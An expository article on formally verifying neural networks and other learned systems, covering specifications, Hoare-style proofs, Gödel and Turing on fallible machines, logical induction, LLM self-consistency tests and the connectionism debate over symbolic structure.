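# Formal Verification of Neural Networks and Other Learned Systems

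## What does it mean to verify a program, and what changes when it is learned?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must or must not do. The proof covers every input the specification permits, including the many that nobody will test. Engineers already rely on such proofs for hardware, security protocols and distributed computing (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, *When to Trust AI*, 2023).

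A neural network is also a program, in that it turns inputs into outputs by a fixed series of arithmetic steps, but nobody writes its behaviour down. Its makers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the outputs on a set of examples are mostly right. Evolved programs, which arise from repeated random change and selection, have no author in the ordinary sense either. People disagree about whether anyone can prove that learned behaviour meets a specification, and whether a person who had such a proof would understand the system or only know one fact about it.

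Neural networks and program verification both go back to Alan Turing. In 1948 he described networks of simple units that could learn by what computer scientists now call a genetic algorithm, and in 1949 he proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), the two lines of research then had almost no contact until very recently.

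### A specification for sorting

It is easy to write a bad specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on machine-checked proof, specifies that for every list, the output must be in order and must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items with the same repeats in a possibly different arrangement. Both conditions are needed, because a program that always returns an empty list meets the first, and a program that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

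A postcondition is a condition on the output, and a precondition is a condition on the input. If the precondition fails, the specification places no requirement on the output. The sorting routine's only precondition is that it is given a list of numbers. Inside it, a helper inserts a single number into its place in a list, on the precondition that the list is already in order. If the helper is given the number 2 and the list 3, 1, it returns 2, 3, 1, which is out of order. The fault is in the caller rather than the helper, because the list didn't meet the precondition.

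C. A. R. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when it finishes. One of his examples divides x by y by repeated subtraction, where all variables are non-negative whole numbers. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q.

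The proof uses the equation x = r + y·q, which is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. At the start, r is x and q is 0, so the equation is x = x + y·0. Each pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1, and (r − y) + y·(q + 1) still equals r + y·q. The loop stops when y ≤ r is false, so the remainder r is then smaller than the divisor y. None of these steps depends on particular values of x or y.

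As Hoare points out, the proof does not show that the program ever stops. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 forever. The theorem is still true because it concerns only runs that finish. Anyone who also wants a guarantee that the program stops has to add that to the specification and prove it separately.

### Tests and proofs

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. The Software Foundations chapter includes a test on the first eleven digits of pi, which the routine returns in sorted order. This test checks only one list, while the theorem that the chapter then sets out to prove covers all of the infinitely many possible lists.

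Testing a program on every possible input is seldom feasible, even when the number of inputs is finite. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra gave the example of the multiplication circuit in his university's computer. It multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. He estimated that testing them all, at about 2^14 a second, would take 30,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Showing that a mechanism also works in the untested cases requires reasoning from its internal structure.

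Trying to prove a program correct can expose a bug, as it did with another sorting routine, TimSort. Written in 2002, TimSort became the default in Java, Android and Python, and so ran on billions of devices. In 2013 a group that included de Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, tried to prove it correct and could not. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order and stores their lengths until it merges them. It reserves little memory for the lengths because it assumes that each stretch is longer than the next two combined, in which case a few stretches cover even a huge list. After each new stretch the program checked this condition, but only on the last three lengths. While attempting the proof, the researchers found that this check did not guarantee the condition for earlier lengths. They then constructed an input with many short stretches that crashed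 the program. Checking four lengths instead of three fixed the bug, and the group proved the new version correct in more than two million inference steps.

### Why 99.9% accuracy is something else

Developers of learned systems usually report accuracy, the share of right answers on examples kept out of training. An accuracy of 99.9% is good evidence about how often the system will err on further examples from the same source, but it is not a proof about any example outside the test set. For instance, a look-up table that stores the test questions with their answers would score 100%, yet it could give any output on other inputs.

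The accuracy figure also doesn't specify what the system must do on a given input. A system allowed one wrong answer in a thousand could misread a red traffic light. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which changing a single pixel to green changes the network's answer from red light to green light. A test set of ordinary photographs may not include that picture or anything like it.

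Small error rates also compound. Dijkstra observed that if each of a program's N parts is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct can hardly exceed p^N. For a thousand parts at 99.9%, p^N is about 37%. The same calculation applies to a system that makes a thousand independent decisions in a row.

A specification can include a percentage. Some verifiers calculate the proportion of a set of inputs that leads to acceptable outputs, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call quantitative verification. Someone still has to define the set and what counts as acceptable.

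### Networks, training and evolution

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The multipliers are called weights and the constants are called biases. The most common non-linear function in the networks that researchers verify is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Because nothing loops back, a run always ends, and Hoare's gap does not arise.

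Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three ReLUs:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

The last two terms together always equal x₂. The output is therefore x₂ plus any amount by which x₁ exceeds it, in other words the larger of the two inputs, for every pair of real numbers. That is already a complete proof. Beside it Bollig sets a network of the same shape with other weights:

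0.24·max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

He remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. On 3 and 2 it gives 3.049, on 4 and 9 it gives 9.026, and on 4 and 93 it gives 92.79. These outputs are all close to the larger input, but on 100 and 0 it gives 107.9. So the specification "for inputs between 0 and 100, the output is within 1 of the larger input" is false, and the pair (100, 0) is a counterexample, meaning a permitted input on which the system violates the specification. The statement is true if 1 is replaced by 8. We can prove this with a little algebra, by going through the cases in which each ReLU passes its input on or returns 0.

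A neural network's weights usually come from gradient descent, not from a programmer's choices. The method needs inputs paired with correct answers, and a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. It computes how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Suppose a network has a single weight w and computes w·x, the only example is x = 2 with the answer 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2·(2 − 6)·2 = −16, so increasing w lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises w to 1.8, and the squared error drops to 5.76. Real training adjusts millions of weights or more at once.

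Evolutionary algorithms search without using gradients. They start with a population of candidates, which may be programs, circuits or sets of weights, and a fitness function that scores each one. Altered copies and mixtures of the higher-scoring candidates replace the low-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats. This method suits things made of discrete parts, such as logic gates or program instructions, that can't be changed slightly.

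### What takes the place of the specification

A programmer who writes a sorting routine works from a specification, and parts of the code correspond to parts of it. For example, the helper compares the new number with the head of the list because the output has to be in order, and removing the comparison would clearly violate that requirement. In a learned system, examples or a score replace the specification and shape the whole system at once, so no line of code corresponds to a particular requirement, and neither does a weight such as the 0.33 in the formula above.

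This undermines Dijkstra's remedy, which was for programmers to write only "intellectually manageable" programs, whose structure keeps the proof short, rather than to prove arbitrary programs correct. A trained network is an arbitrary program, because no one designed its structure with a proof in mind. It is still not a black box in his sense, since anyone who has the weights can inspect them all, and verifiers make use of that.

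Learned programs also usually lack a full specification to be verified against. Turing could prove that his routine computed the factorial because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Albarghouthi calls it unrealistic to aim for such a proof in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Bollig adds that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network.

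People can write partial requirements, and these keep the traditional form, in which the output must satisfy the postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition. The most studied is local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. Another, for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, requires the network to turn its own aircraft right if an intruding aircraft approaches from the left. This requirement is exact enough to prove or refute, but it doesn't specify what should happen when the intruder comes from the right.

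### Consistent, complete, sound

Logicians, engineers and the builders of verifiers share a small vocabulary and mean different things by it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent theory | No contradiction follows from its axioms and rules | Hoare's nine axioms for computer arithmetic are true of the ordinary non-negative whole numbers, so they cannot lead to a contradiction. |
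| Complete theory | For every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation follows | The usual axioms for addition and order on the real numbers settle every statement that uses only those notions. |
| Consistent specification | For every permitted input, some output meets all the requirements | "In order, a permutation of the input, and with the first item left in place" fails this test on the list 2, 1. |
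| Complete specification | It settles the required behaviour for every input the system can meet | "In order and a permutation" leaves exactly one correct output for each list of numbers. |
| Sound verifier | It never returns "proved" when the property is false | A verifier that returns "unknown" every time is sound, though useless. |
| Complete verifier | Given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample | Trying all 2^54 multiplications on Dijkstra's machine would settle whether the circuit is correct, after 30,000 years. |

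A theory can be consistent without being complete. Hoare's nine axioms hold for both the infinite set of whole numbers and the finite set of numbers a computer can represent, so they neither prove nor disprove that there is a largest number. Adding one more axiom settles that question, but Gödel's theorem concerns theories of arithmetic that remain incomplete whatever axioms one adds by a mechanical rule.

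A complete verifier can work with an incomplete specification. It can correctly prove the rule about aircraft from the left without checking aircraft from any other direction. The specification may even be empty. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on generating specifications automatically, gives the example of the postcondition "true", which every program meets, so a valid proof of it is worthless.

The same paper also defines "sound" and "complete" relative to an existing program. A specification is sound if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. Under these definitions, a faulty program can have a complete specification that describes its faults exactly. Papers also differ on what makes a verifier sound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and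 genuine counterexamples.

### Proof and understanding

Hoare thought that a proof, besides providing certainty, would probably help in "explaining not only what is happening but why". This is clearly true of his division program, since the equation x = r + y·q is the reason the program works, and a reader learns it by following the proof.

Bollig's network with the decimal weights can still be analyzed case by case. When neither input is negative and x₂ is the larger, the formula reduces to 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂, which is close to x₂. The large errors appear where x₁ is more than about eleven times x₂, because the ReLU with the weights −0.1 and 1.13 returns 0 there. So the case-by-case proof also explains the counterexample. But three ReLUs have at most eight patterns of on and off, while three hundred could have up to 2^300. A verifier may work through many thousands of cases and return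 "proved" without giving this kind of explanation.

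## Can a system that learns be consistent and complete?

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a large class of theories cannot be both consistent and complete. Critics of machine intelligence have used his theorem to argue that machines can't think as people do. The theorem's exact conditions determine whether it supports that argument, or the further conclusion that nobody could ever fully verify a learned system.

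### What Gödel proved

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any theory that meets three conditions:

- The theory is consistent.
- It is effectively axiomatised, meaning that an algorithm can tell whether any given statement is one of its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic is sufficient. This is a set of seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, such as x + 0 = x.

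If a theory meets all three conditions, its language contains a statement that the theory neither proves nor refutes. This version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, includes J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement. Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency.

The proof is easier to follow if we assume that the theory proves only true statements, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* does in its first version of the proof. Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, so that a statement about numbers can also describe which statements have proofs. He then constructed a statement G that is true if and only if the theory has no proof of G. If G were false, the theory would have a proof of it, which contradicts our assumption that the theory proves only true statements. So G is true, and the theory has no proof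 of it. The theory can't prove the negation of G either, because the negation is false.

Adding G as an axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged theory still meets the three conditions, so it has an undecided statement of its own.

A theory that fails any one of the conditions may be complete. An inconsistent theory is complete but useless, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is both consistent and complete, but no algorithm can recognise its members. Some theories, such as that of the whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, are complete because they contain too little arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed that the usual theory of the real numbers is complete even though it has both operations. Gödel's construction doesn't work there because the theory's language cannot single out the whole numbers.

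### Turing's case for fallible machines

Alan Turing answered the objection to machine intelligence in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), about a computer he was still designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He drew the objection from a result closely related to Gödel's, that for certain logical systems no machine can tell in every case whether a formula has a proof. A machine that goes through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of the formula if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision in the end.

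Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Instead of sometimes giving no answer, it could sometimes give a wrong one, as mathematicians do when they try out new techniques. We forgive mathematicians and give them another chance, but we probably wouldn't do the same for the machine. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility.

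Mathematicians have proved that a machine that always answers such questions must sometimes be wrong, but nobody has proved that a machine must answer every question to be intelligent or useful. A sound verifier never wrongly returns "proved", which is possible because it can return "unknown" instead.

Turing also expected machines to change their own instructions. In a passage of the lecture reproduced in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he imagined a machine that still did worthwhile calculations, perhaps more efficiently than before, after its instructions had changed beyond recognition. Its designers would not have foreseen how it came to work. He compared the machine to a pupil who had learned much from a teacher and added much more.

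Turing took this further in *Intelligent Machinery*, the 1948 report in which he proposed learning networks and a "genetical or evolutionary search". He called the networks "unorganised machines" because their connections were largely random until training organised them for a task. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to the report, the laboratory's director called it a schoolboy's essay, and Turing never published it.

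In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) returned to what he now called the mathematical objection. This time he cited Gödel, but preferred a result of his own because it concerns machines directly. For any machine M that answers yes-or-no questions, it is possible to build a second machine, D, that runs M on the question "Will D ever answer yes?" and does the opposite. D answers yes if M answers no, and never answers if M answers yes, so M can avoid a wrong answer only by never answering.

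Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. We may feel superior when a machine fails to answer a question correctly, but we often give wrong answers ourselves. We have also outperformed only that one machine, and another could answer the question that M could not.

Gödel's theorem probably doesn't show that people can recognise arithmetical truths that no machine could list. *First Incompleteness Theorem*, a set of notes from MIT, considers all the arithmetical statements that people can recognise as true by any means. If a machine could list them, Gödel's method would produce a statement that doesn't follow from the list. Yet we seem able to recognise that this statement is true, so it should have been on the list. One way to resolve the contradiction is to conclude that no machine can do what we do, which is why the objection persists. But we could recognise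 the statement as true only if we knew that the list was consistent. The list contains everything we could ever come to believe about arithmetic on good grounds, and it is doubtful that anyone could check all of it.

The 1950 paper ends with a plan for learning machines. Turing proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, rather than writing a program that imitates an adult mind. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it.

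Turing also saw that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what is going on inside it, whereas a person who writes a program to do a calculation aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He thought such machines would naturally be fallible, since a learned process whose results were completely certain could not be unlearned. This is plausible for a machine that is still learning, but it doesn't apply to a trained network whose weights no longer change.

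### Why a fixed network is not a theory

Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning happens when a fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. An abstract machine can't make one, because it is a mathematical object. An error of conclusion is possible only once people attach a meaning to the output. A machine that prints "0 = 1" over and over may be working perfectly, and we call the output false only because we read it as an equation.

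The same distinction shows why Gödel's theorem does not apply directly to a feed-forward network with fixed weights and bounded inputs. The theorem is about theories, which are sets of statements with rules for deriving more, and such a network is a function that maps one list of numbers to another. Bollig's three-ReLU formula for the larger of two numbers, for example, contains no statements that it could leave undecided, and it can't contradict itself because each input has exactly one output.

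We can make statements about the network, such as "for inputs between 0 and 100, the output is within 8 of the larger input". To prove or refute this one, we need addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers, all of which Tarski's complete theory covers. So Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent us from settling whether a specification holds for networks of this kind, although the work may take impossibly long. Some verification problems about systems that run without a time limit are undecidable, but not because the systems are learned.

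Gödel's theorem does apply to systems that assert statements of arithmetic. Suppose a program answers "true" or "false" to every such statement, however long. If its answers never contradicted one another or the seven axioms, the statements it calls true, together with those axioms, would form a consistent and complete theory. The program itself would be the algorithm for recognising the theory's axioms. Gödel's theorem rules out such a theory, so the program must contradict itself or basic arithmetic somewhere, whether a person wrote it or a training procedure produced it.

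A network with a fixed input size can accept only finitely many statements, so some finite table lists the right answer to each of them. The theorem doesn't rule out a network that gives the same answers as this table. But no mechanical method can produce the right table for every input size.

If a learning system adds axioms by a fixed mechanical rule, the theorem applies to all the axioms it will ever add, taken together. Turing made a similar point when he asked how a learning machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe its behaviour completely. He answered that only the less fundamental rules change, while the rules for changing them stay the same. But a learning system may also withdraw statements, in which case it is not building up a single theory. Logicians have studied separately what such a system can achieve.

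### Right in the end, without knowing when

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied procedures that may change their answers. Such a procedure succeeds if it changes its answer only finitely many times and the last answer is right. This is called learning in the limit, and it makes Turing's 1947 suggestion precise.

The standard example is the question of whether a program ever halts. The method is to output "does not halt" at the start, run the program step by step, and switch to "halts" if it stops. Hoare's division program, which subtracts the divisor from the remainder until the remainder is smaller, works well as an illustration:

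| Passes through the loop | Remainder in 7 ÷ 2 | Guess | Remainder in 7 ÷ 0 | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | does not halt | 7 | does not halt |
| 1 | 5 | does not halt | 7 | does not halt |
| 2 | 3 | does not halt | 7 | does not halt |
| 3 | 1, and the program stops | halts | 7 | does not halt |
| 4 | – | halts | 7 | does not halt |

The guess for 7 ÷ 2 is wrong at first and changes once, while the guess for 7 ÷ 0 is right from the start and never changes. For every program, the guess is eventually right after at most one change.

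The difficulty is knowing when the guess is final. A guess of "halts" can't change, but a guess of "does not halt" might. For 7 ÷ 0, we know that "does not halt" is final because subtracting 0 leaves the 7 unchanged, so the loop never ends. But no method can establish this for all programs. If a method could always eventually show that the guess had become final, we could wait for that result and then read the guess. This would let us decide whether any given program halts, which Turing's argument with the machines M and D shows is impossible.

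No procedure that learns in the limit can decide the harder question of whether a program halts on every possible input, even if the procedure may change its answer any finite number of times.

Someone who retrains a network whenever a test exposes an error is in a similar position. The latest version may never need another correction, but the absence of new errors so far doesn't show that. But they can also stop training and try to prove that the current network has the property.

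These guesses can also contradict each other for a time. Suppose one program halts at step 1,000, and a second program is the same except for one extra step at the end. The second must halt if the first does, but after 1,000 steps the guesses are "halts" for the first and "does not halt" for the second. One step later, the second guess changes to "halts" and the two agree.

### Prices for unproved statements

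Mathematicians often have good evidence for a statement they can't yet prove, and a yes-or-no guess doesn't express how strong that evidence is. A probability would, but the ordinary laws of probability don't allow this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as any mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it.

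Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a market. Each logical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price of its share, so at a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A slow process of deduction produces theorems one after another, and the reasoner updates the prices each day.

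The prices must meet one condition, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the logical induction criterion. Roughly, no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

For example, suppose a program takes a number and returns a number, and the market prices both "the output for 7 is 0" and "the output for 7 is 1" at 60 cents. At most one of these claims is true, so a trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20, will owe at most $1, and makes at least 20 cents without running the program. If the market repeated the mistake for the inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, the same strategy would earn money without limit. The criterion forbids this, so the two prices must eventually add up to about $1 or less, possibly long before anyone could calculate the outputs.

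But the criterion allows any finite number of mistakes, because the profit from them is limited. On any given day, then, the prices may break the laws of probability.

In the long run, the prices become coherent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment of the same theory, shows by contradiction that every price settles to a limit. If a price kept rising and falling by a fixed amount forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems cost $1, contradictions cost $0, and no statement costs more than a statement it implies.

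Gödel's undecided statements also get prices, which settle strictly between $0 and $1 because deduction never proves or refutes the statements. Every statement therefore ends up with a probability, although the underlying theory remains incomplete. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm and proved that it has all these properties. They call it "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. Like the halting guesser, it gives no general signal that a price has reached its final value.

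### Language models that contradict themselves

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, produce statements that can be checked for consistency. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tests this with questions about time, space and family relationships, which it treats as ways of ordering things. If a model answers that A comes before B and B before C, it must also answer that A comes before C. Models with 7 to 16 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) were often inconsistent. Two stronger models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, did better but still contradicted themselves on some questions.

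These rates depend heavily on the number of items in the test. With three items, there are three questions and eight possible sets of answers. Two of these are circular, so a model that answered at random would contradict itself a quarter of the time. With five items, there are ten questions and 1,024 possible sets of answers. Only 120 of these describe a consistent order, so random answers would be inconsistent 88% of the time. The paper also points out that self-consistency isn't enough, because a model that reversed every order would never contradict itself but would always be wrong.

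*CAPE* (2025) has models rate items from personality questionnaires on a numerical scale. It has 38 pairs with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs with opposed meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A model is consistent on a similar pair if both ratings fall on the same side of 2.5, and on an opposed pair if they fall on opposite sides. Models did well on the similar pairs but poorly on the opposed ones.

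This is weaker evidence of illogical reasoning than it may appear. A model that agreed with every item would be consistent on all 38 similar pairs and inconsistent on all 73 opposed ones. The opposed items also don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can trust what people say about the weather but not about money.

A more recent test, from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), checks whether a model agrees with its own earlier output. The model first generates an output that depends on a concept, then judges that output in response to a related prompt about the same concept. For instance, one could ask it to write a sentence containing a metaphor, then ask whether the sentence contains one. The test measures how often the two uses of the concept agree. A disagreement shows that the model applied the concept inconsistently, but it doesn't show which use was wrong.

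None of these contradictions follows from Gödel's theorem. A short program can put three points in order without ever contradicting itself. The failures were observed in particular models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, and better training might remove them. It is provably impossible, however, for training to produce a program that answers every question of arithmetic without contradiction, or a general method for telling when a guess about halting is final. Neither result is a reason to give up on verifying a fixed network, since the network is a function and the task is to show that it meets a particular specification.

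## Can what a network computes be stated in symbols?

People state requirements using concepts such as a red light or an intruding aircraft. The values inside a network are numbers, and most of them don't match any concept we have a word for. If we could restate a network's computation exactly as rules about red lights and aircraft, we could check those rules against the requirement, much as we check ordinary programs.

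In the 1980s, researchers who study the mind argued about whether what a network computes can be restated in symbols. In the symbolic, or classical, account, thinking resembles a computer program that works on symbols, each of which stands for a concept. Connectionists instead model thinking with neural networks, and many held that no single unit needs to stand for a concept. The arguments were about people, but most apply to any network.

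### Smolensky's levels of description

Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) describes the mind at three levels. The lowest is the level of neurons, and the highest is the conceptual level, where descriptions use the concepts that people consciously apply to a task. Between them is the subconceptual level, which describes the units in a connectionist network. At this level, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

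Smolensky illustrated this with coffee. His critic Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without it. Smolensky replied that the remainder would include features such as "brown liquid contacting porcelain", which belong to coffee in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would leave a different remainder. The network treats these coffee patterns similarly because they resemble each other, but none of them is *the* symbol for coffee.

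From this he drew his main hypothesis, that the "intuitive processor" responsible for skills such as perception and fluent speech has no "complete, formal, and precise" description at the conceptual level. Any description in terms of concepts would leave something out, be informal, or be only approximately right. Conscious rule-following, as when a novice works through instructions, is an exception that concepts describe quite well.

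Smolensky held that a network can be described exactly at the level of its units, by a list of numbers and the equations that change them. He compared the unit-level and symbolic descriptions to quantum and classical mechanics, where the lower-level theory is accurate and the higher-level one is a good approximation under certain conditions.

The hypothesis can't be true of every network. Bollig's network with three ReLUs and simple weights computes the larger of two numbers, and "the larger of the two" is a complete and precise description in ordinary concepts. Smolensky offered the hypothesis as a research programme and said he was not arguing that it was true. He said it would be refuted, and his programme would have failed, if the networks that best model the mind turned out to implement symbolic programs exactly.

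### Soft constraints and hard rules

In a symbolic program, the rule "if a, then b" applies whenever a is true, regardless of the other rules. Smolensky saw each connection in a network as a soft constraint that other connections can override. Suppose unit b turns on when its weighted input is above 0, and it receives +2 from unit a and −3 from unit c. If only a is on, the total is 2 and b turns on. If c is also on, the total is −1 and b stays off. The additional information cancels a conclusion, which can't happen in ordinary logical deduction.

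He and a colleague, Riley, built a model that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if someone increases a resistance. Some of its units represent whether the current and the voltages have gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others each represent a combination of changes that physics allows. No unit contains Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. The units change their values hundreds of times until the network settles, and the network reaches partial conclusions in essentially the same order as a rule-based program.

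Smolensky reported a theorem that this model, given a well-posed question and unlimited time, always reaches the right answer, so under those conditions Ohm's law describes its behaviour exactly. With less time, the chance of an error rises. If the question contains contradictory information, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as possible, whereas a classical logical system could derive anything from the contradiction. This makes the network more useful when its input is faulty, but "the answers obey Ohm's law" is a true specification only if the question is well-posed and the network has unlimited time, which no real run has.

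A different network in the same article has 40 units for features of rooms, such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet. Its weights come from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. Given a ceiling and an oven as input, it settles on a state that includes a coffee pot but no computer. It has no unit for kitchens or bathrooms. Instead, a bathroom corresponds to a pattern of features that fit together well, and the fit is worse without a bathtub. To prove something about how this network handles bathrooms, a person would first have to decide which patterns count as bathrooms.

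### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind cannot be a connectionist network at the level where it represents the world. They agreed with connectionists that the mind has representations. The disagreement was about whether these are built from reusable parts, as sentences are built from words. Their argument from systematicity runs roughly as follows:

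1. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. In general, the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have related ones.
2. If thoughts are structures built from reusable parts, this is to be expected, because both thoughts have the same parts and the same form.
3. Nothing in the design of a connectionist network ensures it. A network could represent one of the two thoughts and not the other.
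4. So thoughts are probably structures built from reusable parts, and a connectionist network without such structures is the wrong model of the mind.

The argument from productivity is similar. People can understand "it's raining", "she knows that it's raining", "he believes that she knows that it's raining" and so on, with no obvious limit. A finite brain can't store infinitely many sentences separately, so it must have a way of building them from a finite stock of parts. People do lose track of deeply nested sentences, but defenders of the argument attribute this to limited memory rather than a lack of rules.

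Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might implement a symbolic mind. *Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists. Their networks are inadequate models of the mind if they can't explain systematicity, and no alternative to the symbolic theory if they explain it by implementing a language of thought.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky had made a related reply in his 1988 article, that the argument worked only against networks in which single units stand for whole concepts. In the networks he had in mind, the pattern for a cup with coffee has parts, although they are approximate and change with the context. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered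 that analysing concepts into finer features was not distinctively connectionist, since classical theorists had long done so when studying speech sounds, vision and word meanings.

### A sentence as a list of numbers

A list of features doesn't solve the problem of order. If a network represents a sentence by adding the lists of numbers for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same total. In 1990 Smolensky proposed tensor products as a solution, which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain in terms of fillers and roles. The fillers here are "cats" and "dogs", and the roles are "subject" and "object". Each has its own list of numbers, for example:

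- cats = (2, 1) and dogs = (1, 3)
- subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1)

To combine a filler with a role, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role. Cats as subject is (2·1, 2·1, 1·1, 1·1), or (2, 2, 1, 1). To represent the sentence, we add up the results for all its filler-role pairs. We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
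|---|---|---|
| Subject | cats: (2, 2, 1, 1) | dogs: (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Object | dogs: (1, −1, 3, −3) | cats: (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The two sums differ, and we can recover the words from them. We get the subject by taking half the sum of the first two numbers and half the sum of the last two. For "cats chase dogs" this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the list for cats. We get the object by subtracting instead of adding, which gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the list for dogs. These are weighted sums, which any layer of a network can compute, and the same weights work for every filler. Recovery is exact as long as no role's list is a weighted sum of the lists for the other roles.

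A network built this way is systematic by design, so tensor products are a counterexample to the claim that networks can't have structured representations. But if the network stores and retrieves its fillers exactly, a symbolic program describes what it does, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that it only implements that program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, some connectionists accept that description, while more radical ones want to remove symbols from the theory of the mind. The same article suggests that, with designs such as Smolensky's, whether a network processes symbols may be a matter of degree.

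If a network computes exactly what a symbolic program computes, a proof about the program is also a proof about the network, whether or not we call the network an implementation. The tensor product shows that such a network is possible, but not that training produces one.

### From rules to a network and back

Researchers can also start with rules and build a network from them. In *Neurons and Symbols*, Garcez (2010) describes a cycle in which researchers translate symbolic knowledge into a network, train the network on examples, run it, and extract symbolic knowledge from it. He traces the idea to the first paper on artificial neurons, published in 1943, which he says arguably described the first such system for simple true-or-false logic.

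A small fire alarm shows how the translation can work. Its logic program is a set of three if-then rules. We give each statement an input unit and an output unit, which are 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. We give each rule a hidden unit that turns on when its weighted input exceeds a threshold.

| Rule | Weights into its hidden unit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fire if smoke and heat | smoke 1, heat 1 | 1.5 |
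| Fire if button pressed | button 1 | 0.5 |
| Alarm if fire and not test | fire 1, test −1 | 0.5 |

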